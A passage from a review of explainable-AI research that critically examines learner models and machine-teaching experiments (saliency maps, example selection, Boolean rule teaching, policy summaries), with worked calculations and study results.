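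A more recent experiment removed both belief projection and suspicion as possible causes. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line, hidden among similar bumps, contained a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B). A heatmap marked the stretch without revealing the class. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. The two classes were equally common, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

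The researchers varied how much of the highlighted area covered the correct stretch.

| Highlighted area in the right place | Fidelity | Participants who could describe the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Fidelity was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, while the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive (p = .059). An accurate map can therefore teach people something about how an AI decides, beyond making them doubt it. But even with perfect maps, many participants stayed near chance while others did very well. Maps of real networks may also be less accurate than these, and users usually have no way to check.

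### Examples chosen without a learner model

Other recent experiments with lay users used examples chosen without an explicit model of the viewer, so they test explanation by examples in general, not Bayesian teaching. Several used prototypes, which are images or parts of images that represent what a network associates with a category. In one experiment in *EPIC* (2025), participants shown prototypes were confident in correct predictions but had trouble identifying wrong ones. In another, participants saw explanations for the two labels the network ranked most likely, and they identified the network's actual choice more often than chance.

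*ProDG* (2026) reports a similar result. Its participants saw one explanation based on the network's top predictions and another based on random labels, and chose the one that they thought matched the photograph. They did better than chance on ImageNet photographs. Müller describes chance as perhaps the weakest standard for judging an explanation, and neither result shows that people would do worse without the prototypes. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that explanations by example often persuade users to rely on an AI even when it is wrong.

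*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) compared two ways of choosing examples. Its 98 participants saw handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that most of them could not read, each with three training images from the class the classifier had chosen. One group saw nearest neighbours, the images that the classifier treated as most similar to the target. The other saw images that were close to the average member of the class in the regions that mattered most to the classifier. Half of the classifier's 36 labels were wrong, and participants rated how correct each label seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

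The typical images made errors easier to spot. People who saw them gave wrong labels an average rating of 2.49, compared with 2.83 for people who saw nearest neighbours. Ratings of correct labels were almost the same (4.33 and 4.35), so the typical images did not simply make people more suspicious of every label. With typical images, the share of correct judgments also rose from 65% to 70%, and people answered about three seconds faster. Nobody judged the labels without examples, so the study does not show whether either kind was better than no examples.

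Participants in this study knew the AI's label and had to judge whether it was correct, whereas participants in the Bayesian teaching experiments had to predict the label. When the AI is wrong, these tasks can require opposite kinds of examples. Flagpoles that look like the barn photograph help someone predict the label "flagpole", but ordinary flagpoles help someone reject that label by making the mismatch obvious. Nearest neighbours, which also look like the target image, were worse at exposing errors. Examples that Bayesian teaching selects to convey a label may therefore be a poor choice for an overseer who already knows the label and must decide whether to accept it.

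## A learner model measured from how people read saliency maps (2022)

When a classifier mislabels a photograph, most viewers start out expecting it to give the right label. Neither of the earlier learner models for everyday photographs captured this expectation. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), Yang and colleagues built a learner model that starts from what people expect. They admitted that in their 2021 experiment they had argued for belief projection but left it out of the learner model, whose predictions correlated only weakly with people's answers.

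The new model also replaces the neural network with measurements of how people read saliency maps. Yang and colleagues wanted a short formula whose parts came from psychology. They rejected training a second network to predict viewers' answers from the maps because nobody would know how it would behave on unfamiliar ones.

### Comparing the AI's map with one's own

The theory begins with belief projection. When people then see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each label, and they shift towards the label whose map it resembles more. Bayes' rule combines the two steps:

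$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here x is the photograph, e is the AI's saliency map and c is a label. The prior $P(c \mid x)$ is how strongly the viewer, before seeing the map, expects the AI to choose c. The likelihood $p(e \mid c, x)$ is the probability that the viewer would have given this map as the reason for c. The sum is over the two available labels.

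The likelihood depends on how closely the AI's map resembles $e^P_c$, the map people would draw for label c:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\left[-\lambda\left(1 - \text{sim}(e, e^P_c)\right)\right]$$

The exponential comes from the universal law of generalization, which the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987. When someone has learned a response to one stimulus, the chance that they extend it to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less alike. The model's only free parameter, λ, sets how fast this chance falls.

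For similarity, Yang and colleagues used the cosine measure, which they took from work by Sloman and Rips:

$$\text{sim}(e, e^P) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,e^P_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_i)^2}}$$

The sums run over the pixels. The result is 0 if the two maps highlight entirely different places and 1 if they have the same pattern.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the theory with a photograph that the AI labeled "quill" when people expected "toaster". To see the calculation, suppose the photograph has only three parts. The numbers in this example are invented.

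| Part of the photograph | AI's map | Map people draw for "quill" | Map people draw for "toaster" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slots | 0.75 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Body | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Similarity to the AI's map | | 0.80 | 0.40 |

With two labels, the formula reduces to multiplying the viewer's odds on "quill" by exp[λ(0.80 − 0.40)], which is about 3.3 if λ is 3. A viewer who gave "quill" a probability of 0.3 before seeing the map had odds of 0.43. Those odds rise to 1.42, a probability of about 0.59. The table shows how the result depends on λ.

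| λ | Factor applied to the odds | Belief in "quill" after the map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the viewer ignores the map) | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.83 |

The model compares both drawn maps with a single AI map, the one participants saw. This is clear from the appendix, but the paper's formula has the AI's map as a function of the label, which could suggest that each label has its own AI map. Yang and colleagues' poster also shows one AI map, placed between a drawn map for "toaster" and one for "quill".

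Only the difference between the two similarities matters, so the theory predicts that a map won't change anyone's mind if people would highlight the same area for both labels. This may be why maps did not help with the two similar fox species in Müller's review, since most people would circle the same parts of either animal. Müller also describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues in which maps became less helpful as the features that separated two classes became more alike, as the theory would predict.

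The learner model's prediction for vague maps is less plausible. In the toaster example, a map that is bright almost everywhere has a similarity of 0.58 to the small area drawn for "quill" and 0.82 to the larger area drawn for "toaster". With λ at 3, belief in "quill" would fall from 0.30 to 0.17. But such a map gives almost no information about what the AI used, so a real viewer might ignore it.

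### Four groups of participants

The test used the 89 trials from the adversarial study, with the same choices between the true label and a false one. The AI was wrong on 59 of these trials. Pilot work had shown no clear difference between ordinary and adversarial errors, so Yang and colleagues treated all 59 alike. They registered their hypotheses, models and analyses before collecting the data.

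Separate groups of people supplied the prior, the drawn maps and the answers that the model had to predict.

| Group | Task | People tested | People kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Predict the AI's label without a map | 50 | 41 |
| Explanation | Predict the AI's label with the AI's map | 59 | 46 |
| Drawing, true label | Outline the areas that matter for the true label | 160 | 65 |
| Drawing, false label | Outline the areas that matter for the false label | 80 | 72 |

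For each photograph, the prior was the share of the control group that chose each label. The drawn map for a label was the average of all the outlines from the relevant drawing group.

The two drawing groups received slightly different instructions. One was told to enclose the object that the true label named. The other was told to enclose "the critical regions you believe the robot attended to" in finding the false label, which meant guessing about a machine rather than locating an object. The theory requires both maps to be explanations that viewers would give themselves, and it is not obvious that either instruction produces exactly that.

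The researchers also dropped 59% of the people who drew for the true label, compared with 10% of those who drew for the false label. They excluded people whose outlines strayed far from the group's average, reasoning that inattentive people draw in odd places. But this rule also removes attentive people who see a picture differently from everyone else. The registered rule was stricter and would have removed 82% of the true-label group and 65% of the false-label group. Yang and colleagues relaxed it after collecting the data, their only departure from the plan. They report that the stricter rule leads to the same conclusions.

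### What the maps changed

The control group chose the true label 73% of the time, which the paper treats as confirmation of belief projection. As in the earlier experiments, people who merely thought that AI is accurate would have done the same. The model doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because its prior comes directly from the control group's answers.

The table gives average fidelity, calculated from the published regressions, along with the model's predictions.

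| | AI wrong (59 photographs) | AI right (30 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 33% | 86% |
| With maps | 47% | 83% |
| With maps, as predicted by the model | 45% | 84% |

Saliency maps raised fidelity by 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong (p < .0001) and lowered it by about 3 points when the AI was right. The learner model predicted a large gain on errors and a small loss on correct answers without any information about which photographs the AI had mislabelled. It could do so because the AI's map tended to look more like the map drawn for the true label when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

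The maps seem to have helped people tell the AI's correct answers from its errors, as well as making them more suspicious. The d′ calculated from these averages rose from 0.64 to 0.88, a larger increase than the full explanation produced in the 2021 experiment with everyday photographs. At these rates, maps would improve overall fidelity for any AI that errs on more than about 18% of cases. Still, participants with maps averaged about 59% over the 89 photographs, while someone who recognised every picture and always predicted that the AI was wrong would have scored 66%.

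The effect varied widely between photographs. Fidelity rose by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 17, and fell on 33 of the 89. Yang and colleagues attribute these falls to poor maps, but some were probably due to chance, because each average comes from only 41 or 46 people. Sampling error alone would make the change on a typical photograph uncertain by about 9 points. If every map had really raised fidelity by 8 points, fidelity would still have appeared to fall on roughly 16 photographs.

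### How much the prior explains

The main result is a rank correlation of 0.86 between the model's fidelity and people's fidelity across the photographs. According to the paper, this analysis was not preregistered, but Yang and colleagues' conference talk lists it as the seventh hypothesis.

A high correlation is to be expected because the model starts from other people's answers to the same question about the same photographs. If the control group was sure that the AI would label a photograph "accordion", the explanation group probably tended to think so too, whatever the map showed. The paper does not report how well the prior alone correlates with the explanation group's answers. A rough estimate from the published averages, the spread of the changes and the fit of the regression is about 0.8, assuming that the photographs vary equally around their averages in both groups. This is an ordinary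 correlation, so it isn't directly comparable with the rank correlation of 0.86, but the same method also gives about 0.8 for the full model. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that people compare maps in the way the theory describes.

The comparison with three rival models is a better test, because one of them is the prior by itself. For each photograph, Yang and colleagues fitted λ to the explanation group's answers on the other 88, predicted the answers on the one left out and squared the error. The rivals were:

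- The prior-only model, which ignores the map.
- The L1 model, which replaces cosine similarity with the sum of the absolute differences between pixels.
- The Beta model, which replaces the exponential with a curve that is symmetrical around a similarity of 0.5. Depending on its parameter, it favours either middling similarities or extreme ones, so it breaks Shepard's rule that closer matches always count for more.

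In the toaster example, the Beta model with its parameter set to 2 would lower belief in "quill" from 0.30 to 0.22, even though the AI's map looks more like the "quill" drawing.

The paper gives each rival's extra error compared with the full model, and the last column adds approximate totals. The prior-only total is about 0.035 (0.08² + 0.17²), based on the average change of 8 points and its standard deviation of 17. The other totals follow from the reported differences.

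| Model | Extra squared error (95% interval) | p | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | | | 0.021 |
| L1 | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.010) | .02 | 0.026 |
| Prior only | 0.014 (0.004 to 0.024) | .006 | 0.035 |
| Beta | 0.015 (0.005 to 0.025) | .003 | 0.036 |

The full model beat all three. Its predictions typically missed by about 15 points, compared with 19 for the prior alone, which reduced the squared error by about 40%. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because random variation between small groups of people would by itself produce a total squared error of about 0.008. By that estimate, adding the maps removed about half of the avoidable error.

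Yang and colleagues did not test a fourth rival model, which would have been harder to beat. In this model, any saliency map, whatever it highlights, makes people slightly more likely to choose the false label, as the maps in Yang and colleagues' 2021 experiment did overall. In the new experiment, maps moved choices towards the false label by 14 points when the AI was wrong and 3 points when it was right, or about 10 points on average. Adding 10 points to the prior for the false label on every photograph would give a total error of about 0.025, achieving three quarters of the full model's improvement without using any information about what the maps highlight.

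This crude alternative gets one prediction wrong: that people will lose 10 points of fidelity when the AI is right. They lost only 3, close to the full model's prediction of 2. People evidently took some notice of what the maps highlighted, but it is hard to tell how much because the squared errors differ by only 0.004.

The other two comparisons are weaker evidence about psychology than their labels suggest. Few people would expect viewers to treat a close match as weaker evidence than a middling one, so beating the Beta model does not show that the decline is exponential. A straight line or any other steadily falling curve might fit as well. The L1 comparison was meant to show that people compare maps by meaningful features instead of pixels, but the cosine measure also works pixel by pixel. If the AI highlights the top half of a quill and people circle the bottom half, both measures treat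 this as a mismatch, although a person would see that both maps mark the quill. The researchers also scaled the maps differently for the two measures, which could account for part of a small difference.

### An average viewer

The theory describes what happens in one person's mind, but the experiment tested it on group averages. No participant both drew maps and read them, and the model treats the share of people who chose a label as one viewer's degree of belief.

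Updating each viewer's probability and then averaging can give a different result from updating the group's average. Suppose half of the viewers are certain that the AI will say "toaster" and the other half give "quill" a probability of 0.6. The group's average for "quill" is 0.3, as in the worked example. A map that multiplies the odds by 3.3 leaves the certain viewers at zero and raises the others to 0.83, so the new average is 0.42, while the model gives 0.59 when applied to the original average. If λ were fitted to averages, a smaller λ would absorb this difference, so the fitted value would reflect both how strongly people respond to maps and how much they disagree beforehand.

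Fitting a single number to 89 photographs carries little risk of overfitting, and cross-validation reduces that risk further. The greater limitation is that λ has to be estimated from people's responses to maps, so anyone applying the theory to a new kind of map would have to run an experiment first or assume that the old value still holds. Yang and colleagues argue that the theory will reduce the need for user studies because it applies to any saliency method, but they tested it with one method and one classifier.

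The method also requires many participants. The researchers tested 240 people to obtain drawings for 89 photographs and another 50 people to measure the priors. They acknowledge that the need for human drawings limits the method's use, and suggest that a program might one day generate approximate drawings.

### From predicting maps to choosing them

In this study, the learner model only predicted how people would read saliency maps that the researchers had already made with the random-mask method, whereas in the studies of examples a learner model helped select what people saw.

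Mathematically, a designer could use it that way, with the formula for $P(c \mid e, x)$ as the learner term in the teaching rule and candidate maps in place of candidate sets of examples. The best map for teaching the answer "quill" would match people's own drawing for "quill" and avoid their drawing for "toaster". In the toaster example, a map that highlights only the lever would raise belief in "quill" from 0.30 to 0.90. The AI's real map raises it only to 0.59, because the AI also relied on the slots. This would be troubling because the more effective map would lead viewers to the right label while misinforming them about how the AI reached it.

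This problem is less severe with examples, because they are at least genuine training images. With maps, a designer would have to restrict the candidates to those that describe the AI accurately, and use the learner model only to choose among them. Yang and colleagues propose a modest version of this, using the theory to predict which maps are likely to work before testing them on people.

### Where later evidence fits and where it doesn't

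No study appears to have refitted the theory to new maps or another classifier. Later studies have instead tested its assumptions or built different models of the viewer.

The prior has to allow for people who can predict a machine's mistakes without help. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), 200 people looked at 48 images that a computer had evolved so that a classifier would mislabel them as familiar objects, such as bagels. For each image, they chose between the classifier's label and a label taken at random from another image. In this and seven further experiments, people could anticipate the classifier's answers. This need not contradict belief projection, since the choices didn't include a true label and people may have picked whichever object the image resembled more. The result suggests that what a person would say can be a good guide to an AI's errors when the obvious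 answer is unavailable.

The evidence on the second step, in which people compare the AI's map with their own, is mixed. Several studies in Müller's review deliberately used maps that highlighted areas people consider irrelevant. If viewers judge maps by their resemblance to what they would have highlighted, these maps should have a large effect, but they mostly had little. In one study, people guessed ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. But most of these participants were judging the picture rather than predicting the AI's answer, so they could ignore the map. Other studies in the review fit the theory better. When a map highlighted informative areas, people tended to infer that the AI was correct, and in one experiment, well-placed maps led them to agree with it even when it was wrong.

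The line-graph experiment by Baer and colleagues poses a sharper challenge to the theory. Its heatmap showed where to look but not which class the AI had chosen. Participants had no reason to expect either answer, and a map that shows only location resembles both possible explanations equally, so the theory would predict guessing. Yet people with accurate maps did much better than chance. The theory leaves out their practice with feedback and what they saw inside the highlighted area, because it treats every trial as the first and uses only the map's shape.

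In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) centre their model on learning from earlier cases. They cite the 2022 theory among models that predict people's answers without describing the reasoning steps behind them. To find those steps, they asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions from tables of five attributes, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Some students also saw each attribute's importance to the decision, and some saw which label each attribute favoured.

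Some of the students recalled earlier cases with similar values on the most important attributes. Others added up the evidence for each label, and a few looked only for patterns in the importance scores. Some became confused and ignored the explanation.

CoAX turns each strategy into a formula. The strategies that rely on memory use an exponential rule like Shepard's, but they compare the present case with remembered cases, whereas Yang and colleagues compare one map with another. Older memories also get less weight. At the decay rate Bin Rawshan and colleagues assumed, a case from four time steps ago has half the weight of an equally similar case from one step ago. If the recent case was "Label 1" and the older one "Label 2", the model predicts "Label 1" with a probability of two thirds.

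The researchers then fitted the strategies to the answers of 335 online participants, who each completed two sessions with ten practice cases and feedback in each. All the participants who saw which label each attribute favoured fitted the strategy of adding up the evidence. Those who saw only importance scores used different strategies, and in 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the data, they behaved as if they had ignored the scores. Like saliency maps, importance scores show what mattered but not which label it favoured. If readers of saliency maps also differ in their strategies, a single rule of comparison can describe their average behaviour but few individual readers.

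When participants had importance scores, CoAX gave their actual answers a typical probability of about 68%, compared with about 55% for the best of three standard machine learning models. But CoAX had more parameters to fit to each person. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, its advantage was small with importance scores, and two of the standard models did better than CoAX when participants saw which label each attribute favoured.

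The study did not test CoAX against the 2022 theory, and its tables were poorly suited to one. The labels were anonymous and the researchers chose topics participants would have few opinions about, so there was little belief projection to model. CoAX cannot yet process saliency maps, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest adding a program that first converts the highlighted areas into recognisable features. This would also address the weakness of comparing maps pixel by pixel.

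The same group's second model, tested on 340 people in *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), assumes that viewers choose the strategy that best balances accuracy and time. If so, ignoring a map could be a sensible choice for someone who finds it slow to interpret. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) separates seeing an explanation, making out what it shows and drawing conclusions from it, so an explanation can fail before viewers draw any conclusions. Yang and colleagues modelled only the last step, and assumed that viewers take in every pixel of the map exactly as the computer stores it.

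## Explaining simple rules to a learner who prefers simplicity (2023)

Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2023), in *XAI with Machine Teaching When Humans Are (Not) Informed*, trained a neural network to apply short logical rules to pictures of letters, then tested whether people could work out the rules from labelled pictures. Photographs and X-rays are harder to use for testing a learner model, because viewers already have opinions about them and nobody can state in a sentence what the classifier has learned. The letter task largely avoids both problems. Few people have a prior opinion about whether a picture containing an A should count as a "yes", so they have little to project onto the AI.

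The method is a form of machine teaching. It models a learner who adopts the simplest rule that fits every example and drops that rule as soon as one example contradicts it. The learner model does not use probabilities.

### The network and the assumed learner

The target model is a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier. Each picture contains letters at varying sizes and angles. The network answers according to a Boolean function, a rule built from "and", "or" and "not". An invented example is "yes if the picture contains an A, or both a B and a C". *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI* (2022), a master's thesis from the same project, had already presented a proof of concept and looked at how to measure how complex such rules seem to people.

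The learner's preference for simplicity comes from Karnaugh maps, which Maurice Karnaugh introduced in 1953 to simplify logic circuits. A Karnaugh map is a grid with one cell for each combination of letters, arranged so that neighbouring cells differ by a single letter. The invented rule has this map:

| | Neither B nor C | C only | B and C | B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | no | no | yes | no |
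| **With A** | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Large blocks of "yes" have short descriptions. The bottom row is "A", and the third column is "B and C". Together they cover every "yes", so the full rule is "A or (B and C)", which has three letters. A learner who has seen only some of the cells can fill in the others in whatever way makes the rule shortest.

Some psychological evidence supports the assumption that learners prefer simplicity. Jacob Feldman reported in 2000 that people find a Boolean concept harder to learn the longer its shortest description is. Simple rules are therefore a sensible first guess about what people will learn, though the finding doesn't show that people always settle on the simplest rule that fits.

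### Trading examples against fidelity

Methods that explain an AI with a written rule usually have to trade fidelity against length, because a shorter rule is easier to follow but matches the AI less closely. Håvardstun and colleagues leave it to the viewer to form the rule, so the trade is between the complexity of the examples and the fidelity the viewer reaches. One way to write it is to choose the teaching set S that minimises

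$$\delta(S) + w\,E(S)$$

Here δ(S) is the complexity of the examples, measured by the number of letters present. E(S) is the number of letter combinations on which the learner's rule disagrees with the AI, and the weight w sets how much each disagreement matters. The formula has the same form as Zhu's, but with disagreements in place of the learner's uncertainty.

To score a candidate set, the method goes through four steps:

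1. Label each picture with the network's answer.
2. Find the simplest rule that fits all the labels.
3. Compare that rule with the network's answers to get the fidelity.
4. Weigh the fidelity against the complexity of the pictures.

The table does this for the invented rule, assuming that A, B and C are the only letters and the network applies the rule perfectly. Eight pictures are possible, including a blank one. The learner judges a rule's simplicity by counting the letters in it, so "always yes" and "always no" are the simplest rules.

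| Teaching set | Simplest rule that fits | Letters shown | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank no | always no | 0 | 3 of 8 |
| blank no, A yes | A | 1 | 7 of 8 |
| B no, C no, BC yes | B and C | 4 | 5 of 8 |
| A yes, B no, C no, BC yes | A or (B and C) | 5 | 8 of 8 |

No smaller set than the last one teaches the full rule. The learner needs the picture with B and C to reject the rule "A", because it is the only "yes" without an A. The picture of B alone rules out "A or B", the picture of C alone rules out "A or C", and the picture of A rules out "B and C".

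The full rule uses four more letters than the second set's rule and corrects one disagreement, so the method shows all four pictures if w is above 4. If w is between 0.25 and 4, it shows only the blank picture and the A, which leaves the viewer with a rule that is wrong about one combination in eight. If w is below 0.25, it shows only the blank picture.

### What people learned

In the human studies, participants identified the rules more successfully from the chosen examples than from randomly sampled ones. One analysis compared the average results of three groups, two at a time, with p-values of .001, .03 and .07. Only the first would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons, so the other two differences are uncertain.

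Identifying a rule is a stricter test than fidelity. In the worked example, a participant who concluded "A" would fail to identify the rule but still predict the network correctly on seven of the eight combinations. Random examples are also at a particular disadvantage in identification, because only three of the 70 ways to choose four different pictures from the eight lead the simplicity-preferring learner to the full rule. A large advantage over random examples in identification could therefore accompany a much smaller advantage in fidelity.

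Håvardstun and colleagues also studied the effect of telling people which features were essential. The worked example shows why this should matter. If each of the four pictures uses large or small letters at random, size will perfectly separate the "yes" pictures from the "no" pictures one time in eight. A viewer who doesn't know that size is irrelevant will then find a rule such as "large letters mean yes", which fits every example and is shorter than the true rule. This viewer reasons as the learner model does, but considers more possible rules. Telling people which features matter excludes those extra rules. Otherwise, the teacher would have to vary the size and angle of the letters deliberately, which may require more pictures.

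The paper calls a system aligned when its learner model's prior is similar to the human's prior. In this task, that requires agreement on both which features a rule can mention and which rules are simple.

### When the simplest rule is also the most probable

A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all the rules that fit, whereas the simplicity-preferring learner puts all its belief in one. To compare them, suppose the Bayesian learner's prior divides a rule's probability by r for each letter it contains. Of the 256 possible rules for three letters, 16 fit the four pictures that teach "A or (B and C)". The table shows the Bayesian learner's belief in the true rule after those four pictures, and after adding a blank picture labelled "no".

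| r | Belief after four pictures | Belief after adding the blank picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no preference for simplicity) | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The two learners are almost the same when the preference for short rules is very strong, but when it is weaker, the Bayesian learner remains unsure after a set that convinces the simplicity-preferring learner. The blank picture adds nothing for that learner, so the method gains nothing by showing it, but at r = 2 it raises the Bayesian learner's belief by almost half. If real viewers are hesitant, a set chosen for a learner who is easily convinced will tend to be too small for them.

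The learners agree much sooner if only the best guess counts. In *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching*, Simon and Telle (2023) study a learner that returns the concept with the highest posterior probability, provided no other concept ties with it. In the example, this learner returns the true rule for any r above 1. Every rule gives each picture exactly one label, so if the learner assumes that the pictures arrived at random, all the rules that fit make the examples equally probable, and the prior determines which rule it returns.

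If Bayesian teaching used the simplicity-preferring learner, all the successful sets would tie, much as they did with the fitted learner in the pneumothorax study, and only the designer's weights $P(x)$ could separate them.

### Later work from the same project

In *When Redundancy Matters*, the same researchers (Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) examine what counts as a simple rule. They point out that one concept can have many equivalent representations, and that teacher and learner may not be able to tell which ones are equivalent. For example, "A or (B and C)" means the same as "(A or B) and (A or C)", which has four letters instead of three. A viewer who thinks in the second form may find the rule harder than the learner model predicts.

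Other work has moved to time series, such as sensor readings. *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (2025) replaces a jagged line with a few straight segments, then measures how many segments remain and how likely the simplified line is to keep its original classification. This is again a trade-off between complexity and faithfulness to the AI. But neither measure involves human viewers, so they don't show whether people understand the classifier better.

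The University of Bergen's list of the project's publications, *Papers*, includes no later study that taught people rules about letters, though it does include a 2024 paper on the benefits of model inspection for users of time-series classifiers. The only 2026 entry on the university's *Brigt Arve Toppe Håvardstun* page is a new version of *When Redundancy Matters*.

### A learner who switches hypotheses at random

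Two earlier studies tested different learner models on people. Chen, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Machine Teaching via Explanatory Teaching Sets*, assumed a learner who holds one hypothesis at a time. The learner keeps it while the labels agree with it, and after a contradiction switches at random to another, favouring hypotheses that fit the labels so far. The probability of holding hypothesis h after a set of labels is

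$$P(h \mid \text{labels}) \propto P(h) \prod_{i \,:\, h \text{ is wrong on } i} \nu_i$$

where $\nu_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how readily the learner dismisses a contradiction as noise. If every $\nu_i$ is 0.1, a hypothesis that is wrong about two examples keeps a hundredth of its original weight. The formula is Bayes' rule, so this learner is a Bayesian who acts on one randomly drawn belief instead of weighing them all.

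The teaching sets contain explanations as well as labels. Chen and colleagues split a hypothesis into an attention part, which selects the features of an image to look at, and a decision part, which turns those features into a label. An explanation corrects the attention part directly, with arrows pointing to the features that matter. At each step, the algorithm adds the image that removes the most weight from wrong combinations of attention and decision. The aim was to teach people to classify images themselves rather than to predict an AI, but the problem of choosing examples is the same.

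In simulations, the method beat all the alternatives on five sets of images: invented aliens, invented insects and three pairs of similar bird species. Chen and colleagues then ran five studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with about 30 people for each of three teaching strategies. Participants saw 5 to 12 teaching images, depending on the task, and classified 12 new ones. The gains were smaller than in the simulations, but on average the method ranked first or second of the three strategies in every task.

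The researchers blame noisy participants and a possible mismatch between the assumed hypotheses and the ones people held. The mismatch is plausible for the birds, because the researchers had no data on what novices think. They divided the images of each pair of species into six clusters and built half of the learner's hypotheses by giving three clusters one label and three the other. With the insects, participants had trouble noticing the small size differences that separated the two kinds, while the learner model received the sizes as exact numbers.

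### A learner that is a trained network

In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained one neural network, the student, to guess concepts from random examples. They then froze it and trained a second network, the teacher, to choose examples that led the student to the right concept. Bayesian teaching uses the same single step of reasoning, but its learner model is a formula rather than a trained network.

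The order of training matters. When the researchers trained the teacher and student networks together, the two converged on examples that made no sense to people. In one task, the concepts were properties of simple shapes, such as "red" or "red circle". A sensible way to teach "red" is to show a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, because they have only their colour in common. When the student was trained first and then frozen, the teacher chose such pairs 87% of the time. Random selection produced them 36% of the time, and the jointly trained networks never did.

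In a test with 80 people, participants who saw two examples from the teacher classified 76% of new shapes correctly, compared with 71% for those who saw two random examples (p < .001). That is a difference of two correct answers out of 40. Participants tended to give colour too much weight, though nothing in the student network would produce this bias.

Because the participants in this task saw only positive examples, a learner that prefers simplicity and a Bayesian learner can reach different conclusions. Suppose two random examples of "red" both happen to have a border. The learner that prefers simplicity concludes "red". For a Bayesian learner, the two examples are four times as probable under "red with a border" as under "red", because 12 of the 36 possible shapes are red but only 6 are red with a border. It will also conclude "red" only if its prior favours the simpler concept by more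 than four to one.

In the second test, 60 people learned about lines whose lengths clustered around two values. They saw two example lines and then rated how likely five other lines were to belong. A concept counted as correct only if they judged all five lines correctly, so random ratings would be correct about 3% of the time. People with the teacher's examples, one from each cluster, got 18% of the concepts right, compared with 8% for people with random examples. Milli and colleagues report p < .001 from a test that treats every answer as independent. Comparing the participants' averages instead, using the published standard deviations, gives a p-value of about .01.

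Both groups did badly. The researchers suggest that many people may have assumed a concept had a single cluster, so after seeing a short line and a long one, they expected lines of medium length to belong too. The student network had been trained only on concepts with two clusters, so one example from each cluster was enough to teach it. A learner model that preferred the simpler hypothesis of one cluster would have needed more examples, enough to make the gap in the middle hard to overlook.

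## Choosing demonstrations that explain how an agent acts

An agent is a program that takes a series of actions, such as driving a car or adjusting a patient's drugs. Its policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. A designer can explain an agent by showing a few demonstrations, each pairing a situation with the action the agent took there. The policy is the target inference, and the demonstrations are the teaching set, which researchers call a policy summary.

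Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared two ideas of how people learn from such summaries. They wrote the choice of demonstrations as a machine teaching problem:

$$\max_{T}\; \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k$$

Here T is a set of k demonstrations, M is the learner model, and $\hat{\pi}(T, M)$ is the policy that the learner model predicts from T. The agent's actual policy is π\*, and ρ measures how closely the two policies match.

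### Copying actions or inferring goals

One of the learner models, an imitator, predicts that the agent will do in a new situation what it did in similar ones, without modeling a goal. In Lage and colleagues' version, each situation is a point in a network with stronger links between more similar situations, and the demonstrated actions spread along these links. The selection algorithm adds demonstrations one at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves the imitator with the fewest errors on the remaining situations.

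The other learner model is a goal inferrer, which uses inverse reinforcement learning. It works out which rewards would make the demonstrated actions worthwhile, then plans what an agent seeking those rewards would do elsewhere. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps taken and the amount of mud crossed. Each demonstration rules out some of the possible weights w:

$$w^{\top}\left(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,a')}\right) \ge 0$$

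The term $\mu^{(s,a)}$ lists how much of each feature the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. The inequality means that the chosen action a must yield at least as much expected reward as any alternative a′.

For example, suppose a robot loses one point for every step and an unknown number of points for crossing a patch of mud. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch, the mud penalty must be at least two points. If it later crosses a patch to save four steps, the penalty is at most four. The selection algorithm searches for the smallest set of demonstrations that narrows the possible weights as much as the whole policy would. The goal inferrer is less strict than the inequality, because it treats a less rewarding route as improbable rather than impossible.

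### A small grid world

A grid with three rows and five columns shows why the two learners need different demonstrations. Suppose the top right square is blue and the bottom right square is red. The agent heads for blue, always moving sideways before it moves up or down. It therefore goes right from the 12 squares in the first four columns, goes up from the two lower squares in the last column, and stops on blue.

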